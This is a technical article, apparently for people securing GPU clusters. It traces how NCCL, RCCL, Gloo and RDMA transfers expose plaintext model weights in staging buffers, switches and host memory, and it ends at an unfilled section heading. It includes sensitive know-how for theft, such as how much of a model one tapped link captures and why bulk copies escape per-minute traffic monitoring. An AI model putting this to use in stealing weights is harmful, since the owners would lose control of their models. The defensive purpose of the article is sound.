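# Collective communication libraries and RDMA networking as handlers of plaintext model weights

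## Model weights, GPU clusters and network cards that bypass the kernel

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a neural network, and a copy of them is enough to run the model without its owner's consent. Operators divide a large model's weights among many graphics processing units (GPUs), and software called a collective communication library moves data between those GPUs while the model trains or answers requests. Between servers, the data usually travels by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without that machine's processor handling the data. Weights normally travel this way in plaintext (unencrypted), so anyone who copies them can use them.

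### Why one model fills many GPUs

Memory is the first reason for the split. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) puts the weights of a 100-billion-parameter model at about 200 GB, at two bytes per number, while a high-end GPU has tens or in some cases hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Training often needs four to ten times as much memory as the weights alone, because the GPUs must also hold gradients (the corrections that each training step computes), the state of the optimizer that applies them, and intermediate results called activations. The second reason is time. Using deliberately rough assumptions, the paper estimates that one GPU would need more than three years to train a model of only 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read.

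GPUs can divide the work in several ways. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers, so a 96-layer model on eight GPUs puts 12 layers on each. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer. Plain data parallelism keeps a full copy of the model on every GPU and divides the training data. Its sharded versions, such as ZeRO-3 and Fully Sharded Data Parallel, also divide the weights, and the GPUs collect the missing parts from one another shortly before they need them. A shard is the part of the weights that one GPU holds.

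GPUs are typically installed eight to a server, or node. Inside a node they exchange data over PCI Express (PCIe), the general-purpose bus that connects the cards in a server, or over faster dedicated links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. Between nodes, data crosses a network. Avesani and colleagues distinguish this backend network from the frontend network, which carries saved copies of the model to storage, as well as logs and management traffic. The backend can be very large. PyTorch's *torchcomms* announcement introduces communication software built to scale to over 100,000 GPUs.

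### Collective operations and the libraries that run them

Each participant in a communicating group, usually one GPU, is a rank. A collective operation is a step in which all the ranks of the group take part, and if one of them fails to join, the others wait indefinitely. Suppose four ranks hold one number each. Under the definitions in NVIDIA's *Operations*, all-gather and all-reduce (here with addition) leave them with the following:

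| Rank | Before | After all-gather | After all-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5, 2, 7, 1 | 15 |
| 1 | 2 | 5, 2, 7, 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 7 | 5, 2, 7, 1 | 15 |
| 3 | 1 | 5, 2, 7, 1 | 15 |

All-gather copies every rank's piece to every other rank unchanged. All-reduce adds the pieces and gives every rank the total. Reduce-scatter also adds the pieces, but gives each rank only part of the result. For example, if ranks 0 to 3 hold (5, 1, 0, 2), (2, 3, 4, 1), (7, 0, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 2, 2), a reduce-scatter adds each column and leaves the ranks with 15, 6, 7 and 8 respectively. An all-gather of those four totals would complete an all-reduce.

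One common all-reduce algorithm works this way. The library arranges the GPUs in a logical ring and splits the data into as many chunks as there are GPUs. Each GPU passes chunks to its neighbour, which adds them to its own data in the first phase and copies the finished sums in the second. For data of size M on p GPUs, each GPU sends 2 × (p − 1)/p × M. With four GPUs that is 1.5M, compared with 3M if each GPU sent its whole array to the other three.

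Copying weights between ranks exposes more than adding them does. A rank that receives only the total 15 cannot tell that another rank held a 7. After an all-gather of a sharded layer, however, every rank in the group has an exact copy of every weight in that layer.

Most of what follows concerns three libraries. NCCL, pronounced "nickel", is NVIDIA's library of communication routines for GPUs. According to its repository page, it works over PCIe and NVLink, and over networks using either InfiniBand, an RDMA network described below, or ordinary TCP/IP connections.

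RCCL is AMD's counterpart to NVIDIA's NCCL and provides the same basic collectives on AMD GPUs. AMD's *RCCL Documentation* (2026) lists support for PCIe and a faster link called xGMI within a node, and for InfiniBand, RDMA over Ethernet and TCP/IP between nodes.

Gloo began at Facebook, where researchers used it to help cut training time on a large image dataset from days to one hour, according to Facebook's *accelerating machine learning for computer vision*. The machine-learning framework PyTorch now includes Gloo, and PyTorch's *Distributed communication package* recommends it on CPUs and as a fallback on GPUs if NCCL causes problems.

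Published descriptions of Gloo's network support differ, so an accurate inventory of a cluster's software depends on checking the installed build. Gloo's README, in the copy at ecosyste.ms, lists InfiniBand and RDMA over Ethernet as alternatives to plain IP, but PyTorch lists NCCL as the only one of its backends that currently supports InfiniBand. Gloo can also be present without anyone having chosen it. When a program specifies no backend, PyTorch may set up both Gloo, for data in main memory, and NCCL, for data on NVIDIA GPUs.

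### An ordinary send and an RDMA write

The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls programs' access to the hardware. A program normally sends data by making a system call to the kernel, which copies the data into its own memory, splits it into packets, applies any firewall rules and passes the packets to the driver for the network interface card (NIC), which transmits them. At the other end, the NIC writes the incoming data into memory that the kernel manages, and the kernel copies it again for the receiving program, a step that *SafarDB* (2026) describes. This copying uses processor time, and at hundreds of gigabits per second it can delay the GPUs. Sending data through the kernel also lets the operating system refuse, filter or log every transfer.

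RDMA keeps the kernel for the set-up and leaves it out of the transfers, which is what kernel bypass means. Suppose node A is to write a shard into the memory of node B:

1. A program on B registers a memory region, a range of memory that the NIC may access. As *Dissecting a Small InfiniBand Application Using the Verbs API* (2011) explains, the kernel pins the region, so that it stays at the same physical address and never moves to disk, and the NIC receives a translation from the program's addresses to physical ones. Memory that no program has registered stays closed to remote access, as *The Computer System Trail* (2026) notes.
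2. Registration produces a remote key, or rkey, the number that a remote machine must present to access the region. B sends A the rkey and the address.
3. Each side creates a queue pair, a send queue and a receive queue that together form one end of the connection. The queues lie in main memory, where the program and the NIC can both use them.
4. A's program writes an entry into its send queue with the location of the data, the address on B and the rkey. It then "rings the doorbell", which in *ORCA* (2022) means a write to a register on the NIC.
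5. A's NIC fetches the data and transmits it. B's NIC checks the request against the region's key, limits and access rights and puts the data in place, while B's processor does nothing.

A program can go through the first three steps once and then repeat the last two for as long as the job runs. The Linux kernel documentation's *Userspace verbs access* calls the first three the slow path and the last two the fast path. On the slow path, the kernel records which process owns which resources, stops processes from touching each other's resources, and limits how much memory an unprivileged process may pin. On the fast path, the program writes directly to hardware registers without a system call.

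*RoCE BALBOA* (2025), which proposes adding security functions to the NIC, states that bypassing the operating system bypasses every security feature in it. This is true of each individual transfer, and a firewall in the host's kernel will not inspect a shard as it is sent. The claim is too strong for the set-up, when the kernel still decides which processes may register which memory. After that, the NIC does the checking, and the defences depend on its hardware and firmware.

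One of the NIC's checks uses protection domains, which group queue pairs and memory regions to limit which queue pairs may use which regions. According to *The Impact of RDMA on Agreement* (2019), a queue pair can reach a region only if both belong to the same domain. A server with several clients can therefore give each client its own domain. The domain never appears in the packets, and *Direct Data Placement Protocol (DDP) / Remote Direct Memory Access Protocol (RDMAP) Security* (Pinkerton and Deleganes, 2007) describes it as a local matter. That document is an internet standard for RDMA over TCP, and its model also draws on InfiniBand.

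Rkeys and protection domains restrict remote machines and local programs, but they don't protect against a faulty or malicious NIC. Separate hardware, the IOMMU, guards against that by limiting which memory addresses a device may access. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* ranks a device's direct access to memory as the greatest risk to the integrity of the whole system and presents the IOMMU as the way to confine it. In some servers, however, two devices, such as a NIC and a GPU, can exchange data without going through the IOMMU.

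### InfiniBand, RoCE and direct access to GPU memory

More than one kind of network supports RDMA. InfiniBand has RDMA built in and uses its own adapters, links and switches. RDMA over Converged Ethernet, or RoCE, carries the same kind of traffic on Ethernet. Its first version works only within a single Ethernet segment, while the second wraps each message in the internet protocols UDP and IP so that routers can forward it across a data centre.

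Neither choice hides the weights. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) points out that RDMA has no built-in encryption. Avesani and colleagues add that engineers can often capture and analyse RoCEv2 traffic with standard packet-inspection tools. They mean this as a convenience for people who measure networks, but a thief with access to the right switch port could use the same tools.

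GPUDirect RDMA is NVIDIA's mechanism for letting a NIC read and write GPU memory directly. The GPU exposes a window of addresses on the PCIe bus, and the NIC reads and writes there as it would in main memory. Without this mechanism, a shard on its way to the network first goes from the GPU into the server's main memory. NVIDIA supplies a kernel module that gives its Mellanox adapters this access, and NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client* lists both InfiniBand and RoCE as supported.

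Set-up and transfer are divided as before, except that NVIDIA's own kernel driver pins the GPU memory. Pinning is slow, sometimes taking milliseconds, so NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026) advises programmers to leave memory pinned after a transfer in case the next one needs the same region. As a result, weights can stay accessible to the NIC even when nothing is being sent.

### The trusted computing base and four attackers

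The security question is which hardware and software on this path could read the weights or send them elsewhere, and who could gain control of it. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the weights to stay secret. A component is "trusted" in this sense if its failure would expose the weights, whatever its maker's reputation.

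The components that must be trusted to keep the weights confidential therefore include anything that can read them in plaintext or redirect them. A service that passes addresses and rkeys between nodes when a job starts may never handle the weights, but whoever controls it could point a transfer at the wrong memory. Encryption can reduce the number of trusted components. A switch that forwards only encrypted packets and has no access to the keys can lose or delay the weights but cannot disclose them.

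Who might attack is the other half of the question. Pinkerton and Deleganes sort attacks by whether they come from the network, from the remote end of a connection or from another program on the same machine. For rented GPU clusters it is more useful to separate four attackers by the access they start with:

- An outsider on the cluster network controls a machine or a switch port there but has no part in the job. This attacker may watch packets or forge them. One who can sit between two nodes and pose as each to the other has, in Pinkerton and Deleganes's assessment, essentially the same reach as a malicious node at the end of the connection.
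- Another tenant is a customer of the same cluster, with legitimate access to some of its hardware and perhaps to the same server or NIC. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) considers RDMA's permission model suitable for trusted research clusters but risky in public clouds, because a valid rkey and an address are all that a remote read requires.
- A compromised node inside the job already has a shard, working queue pairs and valid rkeys, and the other ranks send it their pieces in every all-gather that it joins. Encrypting the links does not keep those pieces from it, since it is one of the intended recipients.
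- Someone with physical access can tap a cable, replace a NIC or plug a device into a server's PCIe bus. This could be a burglar, but also a technician, a supplier or the company that owns the building, and the last three have ordinary reasons to be standing next to the machine.

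## Finding which operations put weights on the network

An inventory starts by sorting the cluster's traffic by what it reveals. This depends on which job makes each library call and which array it passes, so the call's name is not enough to identify the data. According to *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), NCCL has five collectives (all-reduce, broadcast, reduce, all-gather and reduce-scatter) plus a plain send and receive, and most of these can carry more than one kind of data. For example, an all-gather moves weights in fully sharded training and activations in some forms of tensor parallelism, and the same pattern moves gradients in the second phase of a ring all-reduce.

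### Jobs and what they send

The table below includes two kinds of traffic not yet described. In expert parallelism, different GPUs hold different "experts", which are sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model. Each token's activations travel to the few experts that the model selects for it. A KV cache holds the attention layers' intermediate results for text that a model has already processed. One server may compute the cache and send it to another.

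| Job | What crosses between nodes | Does it carry weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully sharded training (ZeRO-3, FSDP) | All-gathers of each layer's weights in the forward pass and usually again in the backward pass; reduce-scatters of gradients | Yes, at every training step |
| Plain data-parallel training | One broadcast of the weights at the start, then all-reduces of gradients | Once, but the gradients can be as sensitive |
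| Tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism | Activations and, in training, their gradients | No |
| Weight refresh in reinforcement learning | New weights, from trainers to inference servers | Yes, after every update |
| Loading a model from a peer | Weights, from a server that already has them | Yes, at each start or recovery |
| Checkpointing over RDMA | Weights and optimizer state | Yes, at each save and restore |
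| KV-cache transfer | Results computed from users' text | No |

Real jobs combine several rows, and weights cross the network if any of those rows is marked "yes". In one variant of data parallelism, the job shards only the optimizer's state. Each rank updates its own part of the weights and then all-gathers the result, so weights cross the network at every step even though each GPU keeps a full copy.

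Message size helps distinguish activations from weights and gradients. Avesani and colleagues give the payload of both weights and gradients as P × s bytes, for P parameters of s bytes each. Activations take B × T × d × s bytes, for B sequences of T tokens, with each token represented by d numbers. At two bytes per number, one sequence of 8,192 tokens with d = 8,192 takes about 134 MB, while the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take 140 GB. Message size doesn't distinguish weights from gradients if both use the same precision.

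Although the answer for activations is "no", someone who recorded the inputs and outputs of a single linear layer for enough tokens could solve for its weight matrix. This is far harder than copying weights from an all-gather, because a pipeline stage normally contains many layers with nonlinear steps between them. Activations and KV caches can also reveal what users wrote, so an operator may want to protect them for that reason alone.

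Weights rarely cross the network in ordinary serving. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes servers that load the weights into GPU memory at start-up and leave them there, unmodified, for as long as the service runs. The network therefore exposes the weights during loading, when they may come from storage or from another server. For example, checkpoint-engine, a tool from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, can send weights from the main memory of running servers to the GPUs of new ones (PyPI, *Checkpoint Engine*). A restart or a burst of demand can then put a full copy of the model on the network at any hour.

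Checkpoints, the saved copies of a training run, sometimes travel over the training network instead of going to storage over the frontend network. Gemini, a checkpointing system unrelated to Google's models of that name, uses GPUDirect RDMA and the training network's spare capacity to write checkpoints into the main memory of other training nodes (Bhardwaj, Wang et al., *Checkmate*, 2025).

### When gradients are as sensitive as weights

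A single gradient does not give an observer the model. A complete series of gradients, together with the starting point, is as good as the model. This is because an optimizer is a deterministic rule. From the weights θ, its own state m and the gradient g at step t, it computes

(θₜ₊₁, mₜ₊₁) = U(θₜ, mₜ, gₜ)

where U includes the learning rate and the other settings. Applying U takes no training data and no forward or backward pass. Anyone who has θ₀, m₀, U and every gradient up to step n can replay the run and arrive at the final weights. In the simplest case, gradient descent with a fixed learning rate η, the replay is a running sum: θₙ = θ₀ − η(g₀ + g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁).

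Bhardwaj and colleagues used this fact to build a system that protects training runs from crashes. A programmable switch copies the gradients in transit to a few servers without GPUs, which hold a second copy of the model and run the optimizer step after every iteration. To test the copy, the researchers trained an image model for 500 iterations, interrupting every second one and restoring the weights from the copy. The loss curve matched that of an uninterrupted run. In another comparison, weights and optimizer state agreed to the eighth decimal place. *GoCkpt* (2025) uses the same principle over a few steps. It copies parts of a model at different moments, then applies the later gradients on the CPU to bring the older parts up to date.

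An eavesdropper at that switch would see the same gradients, but would still need the starting weights and the optimizer's settings. Training from scratch starts from random weights, so the eavesdropper would need either those weights or the random seed and the exact code. When a company fine-tunes a public model, anyone can download the starting weights, and the optimizer's state normally starts at zero. The optimizer's settings may be in a configuration file or close to published defaults.

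Bhardwaj and colleagues must capture every gradient exactly once, because a lost one would spoil their checkpoint. A thief could tolerate a missing gradient, because the stolen model would be only slightly wrong and probably still useful. In plain gradient descent, a missing step leaves an error the size of one update, and later steps do not enlarge it because the replay uses recorded gradients.

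The bigger obstacle is that the thief has to watch every data-parallel group from the starting checkpoint onwards, possibly for months. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, which trained with 128 such groups, Bhardwaj and colleagues count 256 streams to copy. They propose extending their own system to fully sharded training by copying the parameters from the all-gathers. A thief could do the same and would not need to follow the gradients, since the all-gathers carry the weights themselves. For an inventory, it is reasonable to class gradients with weights when a run starts from a public or leaked checkpoint, and one level below them otherwise.

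### What one link carries in a ring all-gather

A tap on a single link can capture nearly a whole model. Suppose k ranks in a ring each hold S/k bytes of a model's S bytes of weights. Each rank passes pieces to its neighbour, as in the second phase of a ring all-reduce. After k − 1 rounds every rank has all k pieces, so the link into each rank has carried the k − 1 pieces it lacked at the start.

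Each link carries one piece of S/k bytes per round for k − 1 rounds, or S(k − 1)/k bytes in total. The link into a given rank carries every piece except the one that rank held at the start.

For 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, S is 140 GB. With 64 ranks, each piece is about 2.19 GB and each link carries 63 of them, or about 138 GB. An observer on one link misses one piece, or 1.6% of the model, which every other link in the ring carries.

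These are totals over many smaller operations, because the framework gathers a layer or a block at a time and frees the memory after use. If it gathers everything once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass, about 276 GB crosses each link per training step. The observer misses the same slice of each layer at every step because, as Hu and colleagues explain, NCCL sets up its rings when the group starts and then reuses them.

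The count also holds for finished gradients in the second phase of a ring all-reduce. Bhardwaj and colleagues use this in a system that gets the complete set by copying everything the last rank sends in that phase, plus one chunk from the first rank.

Sixty-four ranks usually means eight nodes with eight GPUs each, so most links in the ring run inside a node and only the links between nodes use the network. NCCL also divides an operation into channels, which handle separate parts of the data and can leave the node through different NICs. If the channels spread the load evenly over eight NICs, each NIC carries about 17 GB. A tap on one cable then captures an eighth of the weights, in slices from every layer, which is not a working model. A switch that serves all eight NICs still forwards the full 138 GB.

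Other algorithms route the data differently, but each rank still starts with S/k bytes and must receive the rest. A node with eight of the 64 ranks must therefore receive at least seven-eighths of the model, or 122.5 GB, from outside the node.

### Systems that refresh weights over RDMA

Reinforcement learning routinely copies whole models between servers. Inference servers generate responses, trainers use these to update the weights, and the new weights go back to the inference servers. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that at ByteDance this typically happens every few minutes to every few tens of minutes, and that at scale each update sends terabytes of weights to thousands of GPUs. Some jobs avoid the transfer to separate servers by running training and inference on the same GPUs, as LMSYS (2026) did with the open model Kimi K3.

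Speed matters because GPUs often sit idle until the transfer ends. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) found that GPUs in one production job spent up to 27% of the running time stalled on weight transfer.

In the standard method, the trainers gather the weights and one rank uses NCCL to broadcast them to every inference GPU. Hao, Hegde and colleagues point out in *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* (2026) that with eight-way tensor parallelism, each GPU then keeps an eighth of every weight matrix and discards the rest. This waste is also a security problem, because the whole model passes through every inference GPU. Several newer systems send each GPU only what it needs. They also use libraries other than NCCL, so an inventory limited to NCCL would miss them. Adding such a library can be quick. A coding agent took 24.5 minutes, not counting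 the experiments it waited for, to add Jiang and colleagues' library to an existing training framework.

Perplexity's TransferEngine follows a schedule fixed at the start, when a controller script collects the name, shape and sharding of every parameter on both sides and decides which training GPU will send what to which inference GPU. After each training step, the training GPUs write the weights straight into the inference GPUs' memory without involving software on the receiving servers. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an update took 1.2 seconds for Kimi K2, Moonshot's trillion-parameter model. On the rank they profiled, reassembling the sharded weights took 518 milliseconds and waiting for other ranks took 357, while nearly all of the network transfer overlapped with other work. Gloo synchronises the groups over Ethernet.

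Moonshot's checkpoint-engine instead starts with sharded weights in main memory, copies them to GPUs, broadcasts them and lets each inference server select its part. It serves new machines through the peer-to-peer mode mentioned above, which uses the transfer engine from Mooncake, a system that moves KV caches between servers. TensorHub and WeightBridge also build on Mooncake's engine. In TensorHub, a central server handles only references to the weights. A worker that needs weights gets their location from that server and then reads them directly from another worker's GPU.

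NVIDIA's NIXL is a point-to-point library of the same kind. Hao and colleagues used it to let inference servers pull their parts of Kimi K2's weights from the trainers.

| System | Transfer | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransferEngine | Kimi K2, 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs, one byte per parameter at the receiver | 1.2 s | Licker and colleagues |
| checkpoint-engine, broadcast | Kimi K2, 256 GPUs, one byte per parameter | 21.5 s | PyPI |
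| checkpoint-engine with Mooncake | The same model and cluster, updating at most 16 GPUs | 34.5 s | PyPI |
| NIXL | Kimi K2, 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs, two bytes per parameter | 7.53 s | Hao and colleagues |
| TensorHub with Mooncake | Mock trillion-parameter model, 768 training GPUs and 256 inference GPUs | 3.1 s on average | Ye and colleagues |

Jiang and colleagues give a lower bound on these times, set by the network's bandwidth. A transfer takes at least as long as the larger of M/B_T and the highest M_v/B_v, where M is the size of the model, B_T is the trainers' combined outgoing bandwidth, M_v is the size of the weights that inference node v needs, and B_v is that node's incoming bandwidth. Their own system took 2.12 times this minimum to transfer Kimi K2 (2.05 TB) on 64 nodes. With each inference node needing a quarter of the model and having 400 GB/s of incoming bandwidth,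 that is roughly 2.7 seconds.

A single node with eight 400 Gb/s NICs can carry 3,200 Gb/s, or 400 GB/s, so 1 TB takes 2.5 seconds. That is about the size of Kimi K2, whose published files total 958.52 GB according to Willison (2025) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*. LMSYS reports that the newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take 14 seconds at two bytes each.

Ye and colleagues' test is very close to the 1 TB case. Each copy of their mock model took up about 1.06 TB on two nodes with four 400 Gb/s NICs each. The ideal time was 2.6 seconds, half a second less than the measured average. Perplexity's result is faster than 2.5 seconds because many nodes receive at once. Four nodes that share one copy could receive 1 TB in about 0.6 seconds. The NIXL transfer could in theory have finished in 1.25 seconds, but the inference software had to take the trainers' eight pipeline stages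 one after another, which raised the practical minimum to 5 seconds.

### Spotting a bulk copy inside the cluster

A thief with access to this network could copy the weights at the same speeds and finish before anyone could respond to most alarms. If a monitoring system reads the NICs' byte counters once a minute, a 2.5-second transfer at full speed raises the average load for that minute by about 4 percentage points, and training and weight refreshes already cause bursts of that size. A thief using only 1% of the bandwidth could still finish in just over four minutes.

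The destination of a transfer is a better clue than its volume. TransferEngine and WeightBridge both plan in advance what each GPU will send and to which GPU, so an operator can compare actual connections with the plan and investigate any receiver that isn't in it. This is harder when servers come and go. ByteDance runs some of its inference workers on spare GPUs that the cluster may reclaim at any moment, and TensorHub lets a new worker fetch the weights from any other worker that has them. In these systems it is normal for an unfamiliar worker to read the weights, and security depends on the decision to let a worker join. Logs on the machine that holds the weights may not help much, because an RDMA read does not involve that machine's processor. Switch counters and records of who opened which connection are more promising.

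A copy in another node's memory is still inside the data centre. Moving it out is a separate, slower step, usually over different equipment. The two ByteDance data centres in Ye and colleagues' experiments connect only through one 200 Gb/s NIC per machine, using TCP. Sending 1 TB over such a NIC takes at least 40 seconds, 16 times as long as over the eight RDMA NICs. When every group of inference GPUs fetched a 9-billion-parameter model over this connection, each GPU waited 7.8 seconds. When only the first group fetched it and the others copied it from that group over local RDMA, the others waited 0.45 seconds.

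Internet connections are often slower still. Sending 1 TB takes about 13 minutes at 10 Gb/s and more than two hours at 1 Gb/s, which is long enough for an operator to notice and cut the connection. Limits on outbound traffic can make the transfer take much longer, but they don't stop a thief who can write the weights to a drive and carry it out, since 1 TB fits on one solid-state disk.

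## Following a weight shard from one GPU to another

When a shard moves between two nodes, NCCL normally makes two plaintext copies in addition to those at the source and destination. Hu and colleagues give the most detailed published account of the route, but they analysed version 2.19.1. Some of their findings no longer hold for the version covered by NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.31.2*, which is twelve minor releases later.

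In this example, a model with 70 billion parameters in 80 equal layers is sharded over 64 GPUs at two bytes per parameter. Each layer occupies 1.75 GB, and each GPU holds 27.3 MB of it. GPU A is about to send its 27.3 MB of one layer to GPU B, its ring neighbour on another node.

### Set-up, where the kernel takes part

Ranks communicate through a communicator, the NCCL object that represents a group of GPUs. Each rank joins using an identifier shared by the whole group. NCCL then detects how the GPUs, NICs and PCIe switches are connected, arranges the ranks in rings and trees, and divides the work into channels. According to NVIDIA's *Environment Variables*, NCCL versions since 2.22 by default wait to establish connections until the first operation that needs them.

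For each channel NCCL allocates a fixed-size staging buffer on both sides. On the fastest route these buffers are in GPU memory, and the proxy thread, a CPU thread that manages NCCL's network operations, registers them with the NIC. As with any registration, the kernel takes part, here in one of two ways:

- nvidia-peermem, called nv_peer_mem in older texts, is NVIDIA's kernel module for this purpose. It connects the GPU driver to the RDMA drivers.
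- DMA-BUF is a general Linux mechanism for sharing buffers between drivers. The GPU driver exports the buffer and the NIC's driver imports it, so NVIDIA's extra module is unnecessary. NCCL has supported DMA-BUF since version 2.13 and enables it by default if the kernel and drivers allow.

Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025) describe NCCLX, Meta's extension of NCCL, in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*. They report that registering a medium-sized buffer takes from hundreds of microseconds to a few milliseconds, with occasional delays of 100 milliseconds. They suspect that processes on the same machine compete for a lock in the GPU's RDMA driver. Registering a few small buffers once and copying everything through them avoids most of this registration time. A kernel log of registrations would therefore show that NCCL had registered a staging buffer, but not what later passed through it.

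### One hop, step by step

For large messages NCCL uses a protocol called Simple, which gives each channel a 4 MiB staging buffer with eight slots of 512 KiB. If the NIC can reach GPU memory directly, one chunk of the shard travels as follows:

1. B's proxy thread sends A a clear-to-send message with the address and rkey of free space in B's staging buffer. This message is itself a small RDMA write. It has its own queue pair, so that bulk data does not delay it.
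2. A's GPU copies the chunk from the model's memory into a slot of A's staging buffer.
3. A's proxy thread sees that the slot is full and posts an RDMA write to the NIC, using the address and rkey from B. The last write request also carries a completion notice.
4. A's NIC reads the slot from GPU memory over PCIe and sends the contents as packets.
5. B's NIC checks the rkey and writes the data into B's staging buffer, which is also in GPU memory.
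6. B's proxy thread issues a dummy RDMA read on a queue pair connected to itself. The read never leaves the node, but it can't finish until the earlier PCIe writes have reached the GPU. This "flush" keeps the GPU from using incomplete data. Hu and colleagues assign it to the sender, although in their own account it follows the last receive.
7. B's GPU copies the chunk to its place in the output buffer. In a ring all-gather it also copies the chunk into the staging buffer for the next GPU in the ring.

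The steps overlap because the GPU can fill one slot while the NIC sends another. A's piece of the layer fills 53 slots. At 400 Gb/s, the NIC takes about 10 microseconds to send each slot, or just over half a millisecond in total.

The clear-to-send message, like the weights, crosses the network unencrypted, so anyone who captures it learns an address and a valid rkey. On this route the rkey grants access only to NCCL's staging buffer, not to the memory where the model is stored.

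Plaintext weights from this one layer therefore rest in the following places:

| Place | What it holds | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Model memory on A | A's 27.3 MB of the layer | Until an optimizer step replaces the values |
| Staging buffer on A | Up to 4 MiB per channel | Until later chunks overwrite it |
| NICs and switches | Packets in transit | Usually microseconds, longer in a congested switch |
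| Staging buffer on B | Up to 4 MiB per channel | Until later chunks overwrite it |
| Output buffer on B | The whole layer, 1.75 GB, once the all-gather ends | Until the framework reuses the memory |

Switches can hold more than a few packets. Si and colleagues write that Meta relies on switches with deep buffers to absorb bursts of training traffic.

Hu and colleagues describe no step in the pipeline that clears a slot after use, and NVIDIA documents no setting that would. At full speed, new data replaces all eight slots in under a tenth of a millisecond, but when traffic stops, the last data to arrive stays in them. With eight channels, the staging buffers for one connection hold 32 MiB, enough for an entire 27.3 MB piece of a layer.

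The output buffer exposes more, because it holds every rank's piece. PyTorch keeps freed GPU memory for reuse and does not normally clear it, so a layer's weights can stay in memory after the tensor that held them is freed. An operator can check for this by filling the weights with a recognisable pattern, running an all-gather and then searching GPU memory for the pattern. Without such a test on the installed versions, it is safer to assume that recent weights are still in memory.

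### When weights pass through host memory

Hu and colleagues write that with GPUDirect RDMA, transfers bypass the CPU and host memory entirely. That is accurate for the data on the route above, but NCCL has other routes and selects among them automatically.

Small messages can take one of these. NCCL has three protocols, with these default buffers in version 2.19.1:

| Protocol | Main use | Buffer per channel | Slot | Data per slot | Staging buffer when GPUDirect RDMA is available |
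|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Large messages | 4 MiB | 512 KiB | 512 KiB | GPU memory |
| LL128 | Small and medium messages on suitable hardware | About 4,800 KiB | 600 KiB | 562.5 KiB | GPU memory |
| LL (low latency) | Small messages | 256 KiB | 32 KiB | 16 KiB | Host memory |

NVIDIA still lists 4 MiB as the default buffer size. The LL protocol sends four bytes of data followed by a four-byte flag that marks them as valid. The CPU polls these flags to find out when the data is ready to send. Polling GPU memory over PCIe would be slow, so NCCL puts the LL buffer in host memory, even when the NIC can read GPU memory directly. *Enhancing the Performance Analysis of NCCL GPU Collectives* (Cerar, 2026), which refers to version 2.29.2, gives the same location and reason.

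An all-gather of a whole layer is normally large enough to use the Simple protocol. LL is more likely to carry small arrays, such as biases or normalisation weights, if the framework sends them separately. These arrays are a tiny part of the model and would be of little use to a thief on their own. But if a job sends any of them over LL, it is false to say that the job puts no weights in host memory.

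The position of the NIC matters more, because it affects messages of every size. Hu and colleagues state that NCCL uses GPUDirect RDMA only if the GPU and the NIC share a PCIe switch. But according to the current documentation, NCCL chooses a maximum distance to suit the hardware, on a scale from the same PCIe switch to opposite CPU sockets, unless an administrator sets one. Beyond that distance, the GPU copies each chunk into host memory, and the NIC reads it there. Since version 2.27, NCCL has by default made an exception for sends from GPUs with a direct chip-to-chip link to the CPU. Their data passes through the CPU chip on its way to the NIC, but NCCL doesn't stage it in host memory.

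Outgoing and incoming data can also take different paths. On servers without NVLink, NCCL by default stages outgoing data in host memory, even if the NIC is close enough to read GPU memory directly, because reading GPU memory over PCIe is slightly slower on some platforms. Incoming data may still go straight to the GPU. So a cluster of PCIe-only GPUs can have GPUDirect RDMA installed and working while every outgoing shard passes through host memory.

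If NCCL finds no usable RDMA network, it can fall back to TCP/IP sockets. The GPU copies the data into pinned host memory, and the program sends it through the kernel, which makes further plaintext copies. An administrator can prevent an unnoticed fallback by setting `NCCL_NET=IB`, which restricts NCCL to its built-in RDMA transport.

The last of these routes is the shared-memory transport, which NCCL uses inside a node when two GPUs can't access each other's memory directly, or when direct access would be slow. One process writes the data to a segment of host memory and the other reads it. NCCL often uses this route between GPUs on different CPU sockets, since many CPUs handle direct GPU-to-GPU traffic between sockets poorly.

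Even when no data enters host memory, a proxy thread on the CPU holds the addresses and rkeys and decides what the NIC sends and where. Someone who took over this thread could direct a write to another registered region or have the GPU copy its memory to the host. NCCL can also use GDRCopy, an NVIDIA library that maps GPU memory into a program's address space so that the CPU can read and write it. Release 2.31.2 added a way to do this through DMA-BUF. Keeping the data out of host memory reduces stray copies, but the host remains part of the trusted computing base.

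### Paths inside a node

Within a node, NCCL uses NVLink when available and otherwise uses direct access over PCIe. In both cases, one GPU reads or writes another's memory without staging the data in host memory. If separate processes run the two GPUs, as is usual, NCCL 2.19.1 copies the data through a staging buffer in GPU memory. If one process runs both, NCCL can skip that copy.

A third GPU may also handle the data. With a feature called PXN, a GPU using a distant NIC first sends its data over NVLink to a GPU near that NIC, which stages it for the network. NVIDIA enables PXN by default on platforms that support it. Weight refreshes often consist of plain sends and receives. For these, NCCL by default uses PXN even when the first GPU could reach the NIC itself, and collects data from all the node's GPUs on the intermediate one. This makes messages larger but also brings plaintext from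 several ranks together on one GPU. NCCL also uses one large pool of buffers for sends and receives with all remote peers.

Traffic between two GPUs in the same node sometimes passes through NICs. On some servers with two CPU sockets, NCCL sends data from the first GPU through its NIC to the second GPU's NIC, and then into the second GPU. Traffic between nodes can also avoid the RDMA network, because some newer systems extend NVLink across several servers and NCCL can use those links when they are available. An inventory that assumes traffic uses NVLink within a node and InfiniBand or RoCE between nodes will be wrong for both kinds of system.

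### Reductions inside switches

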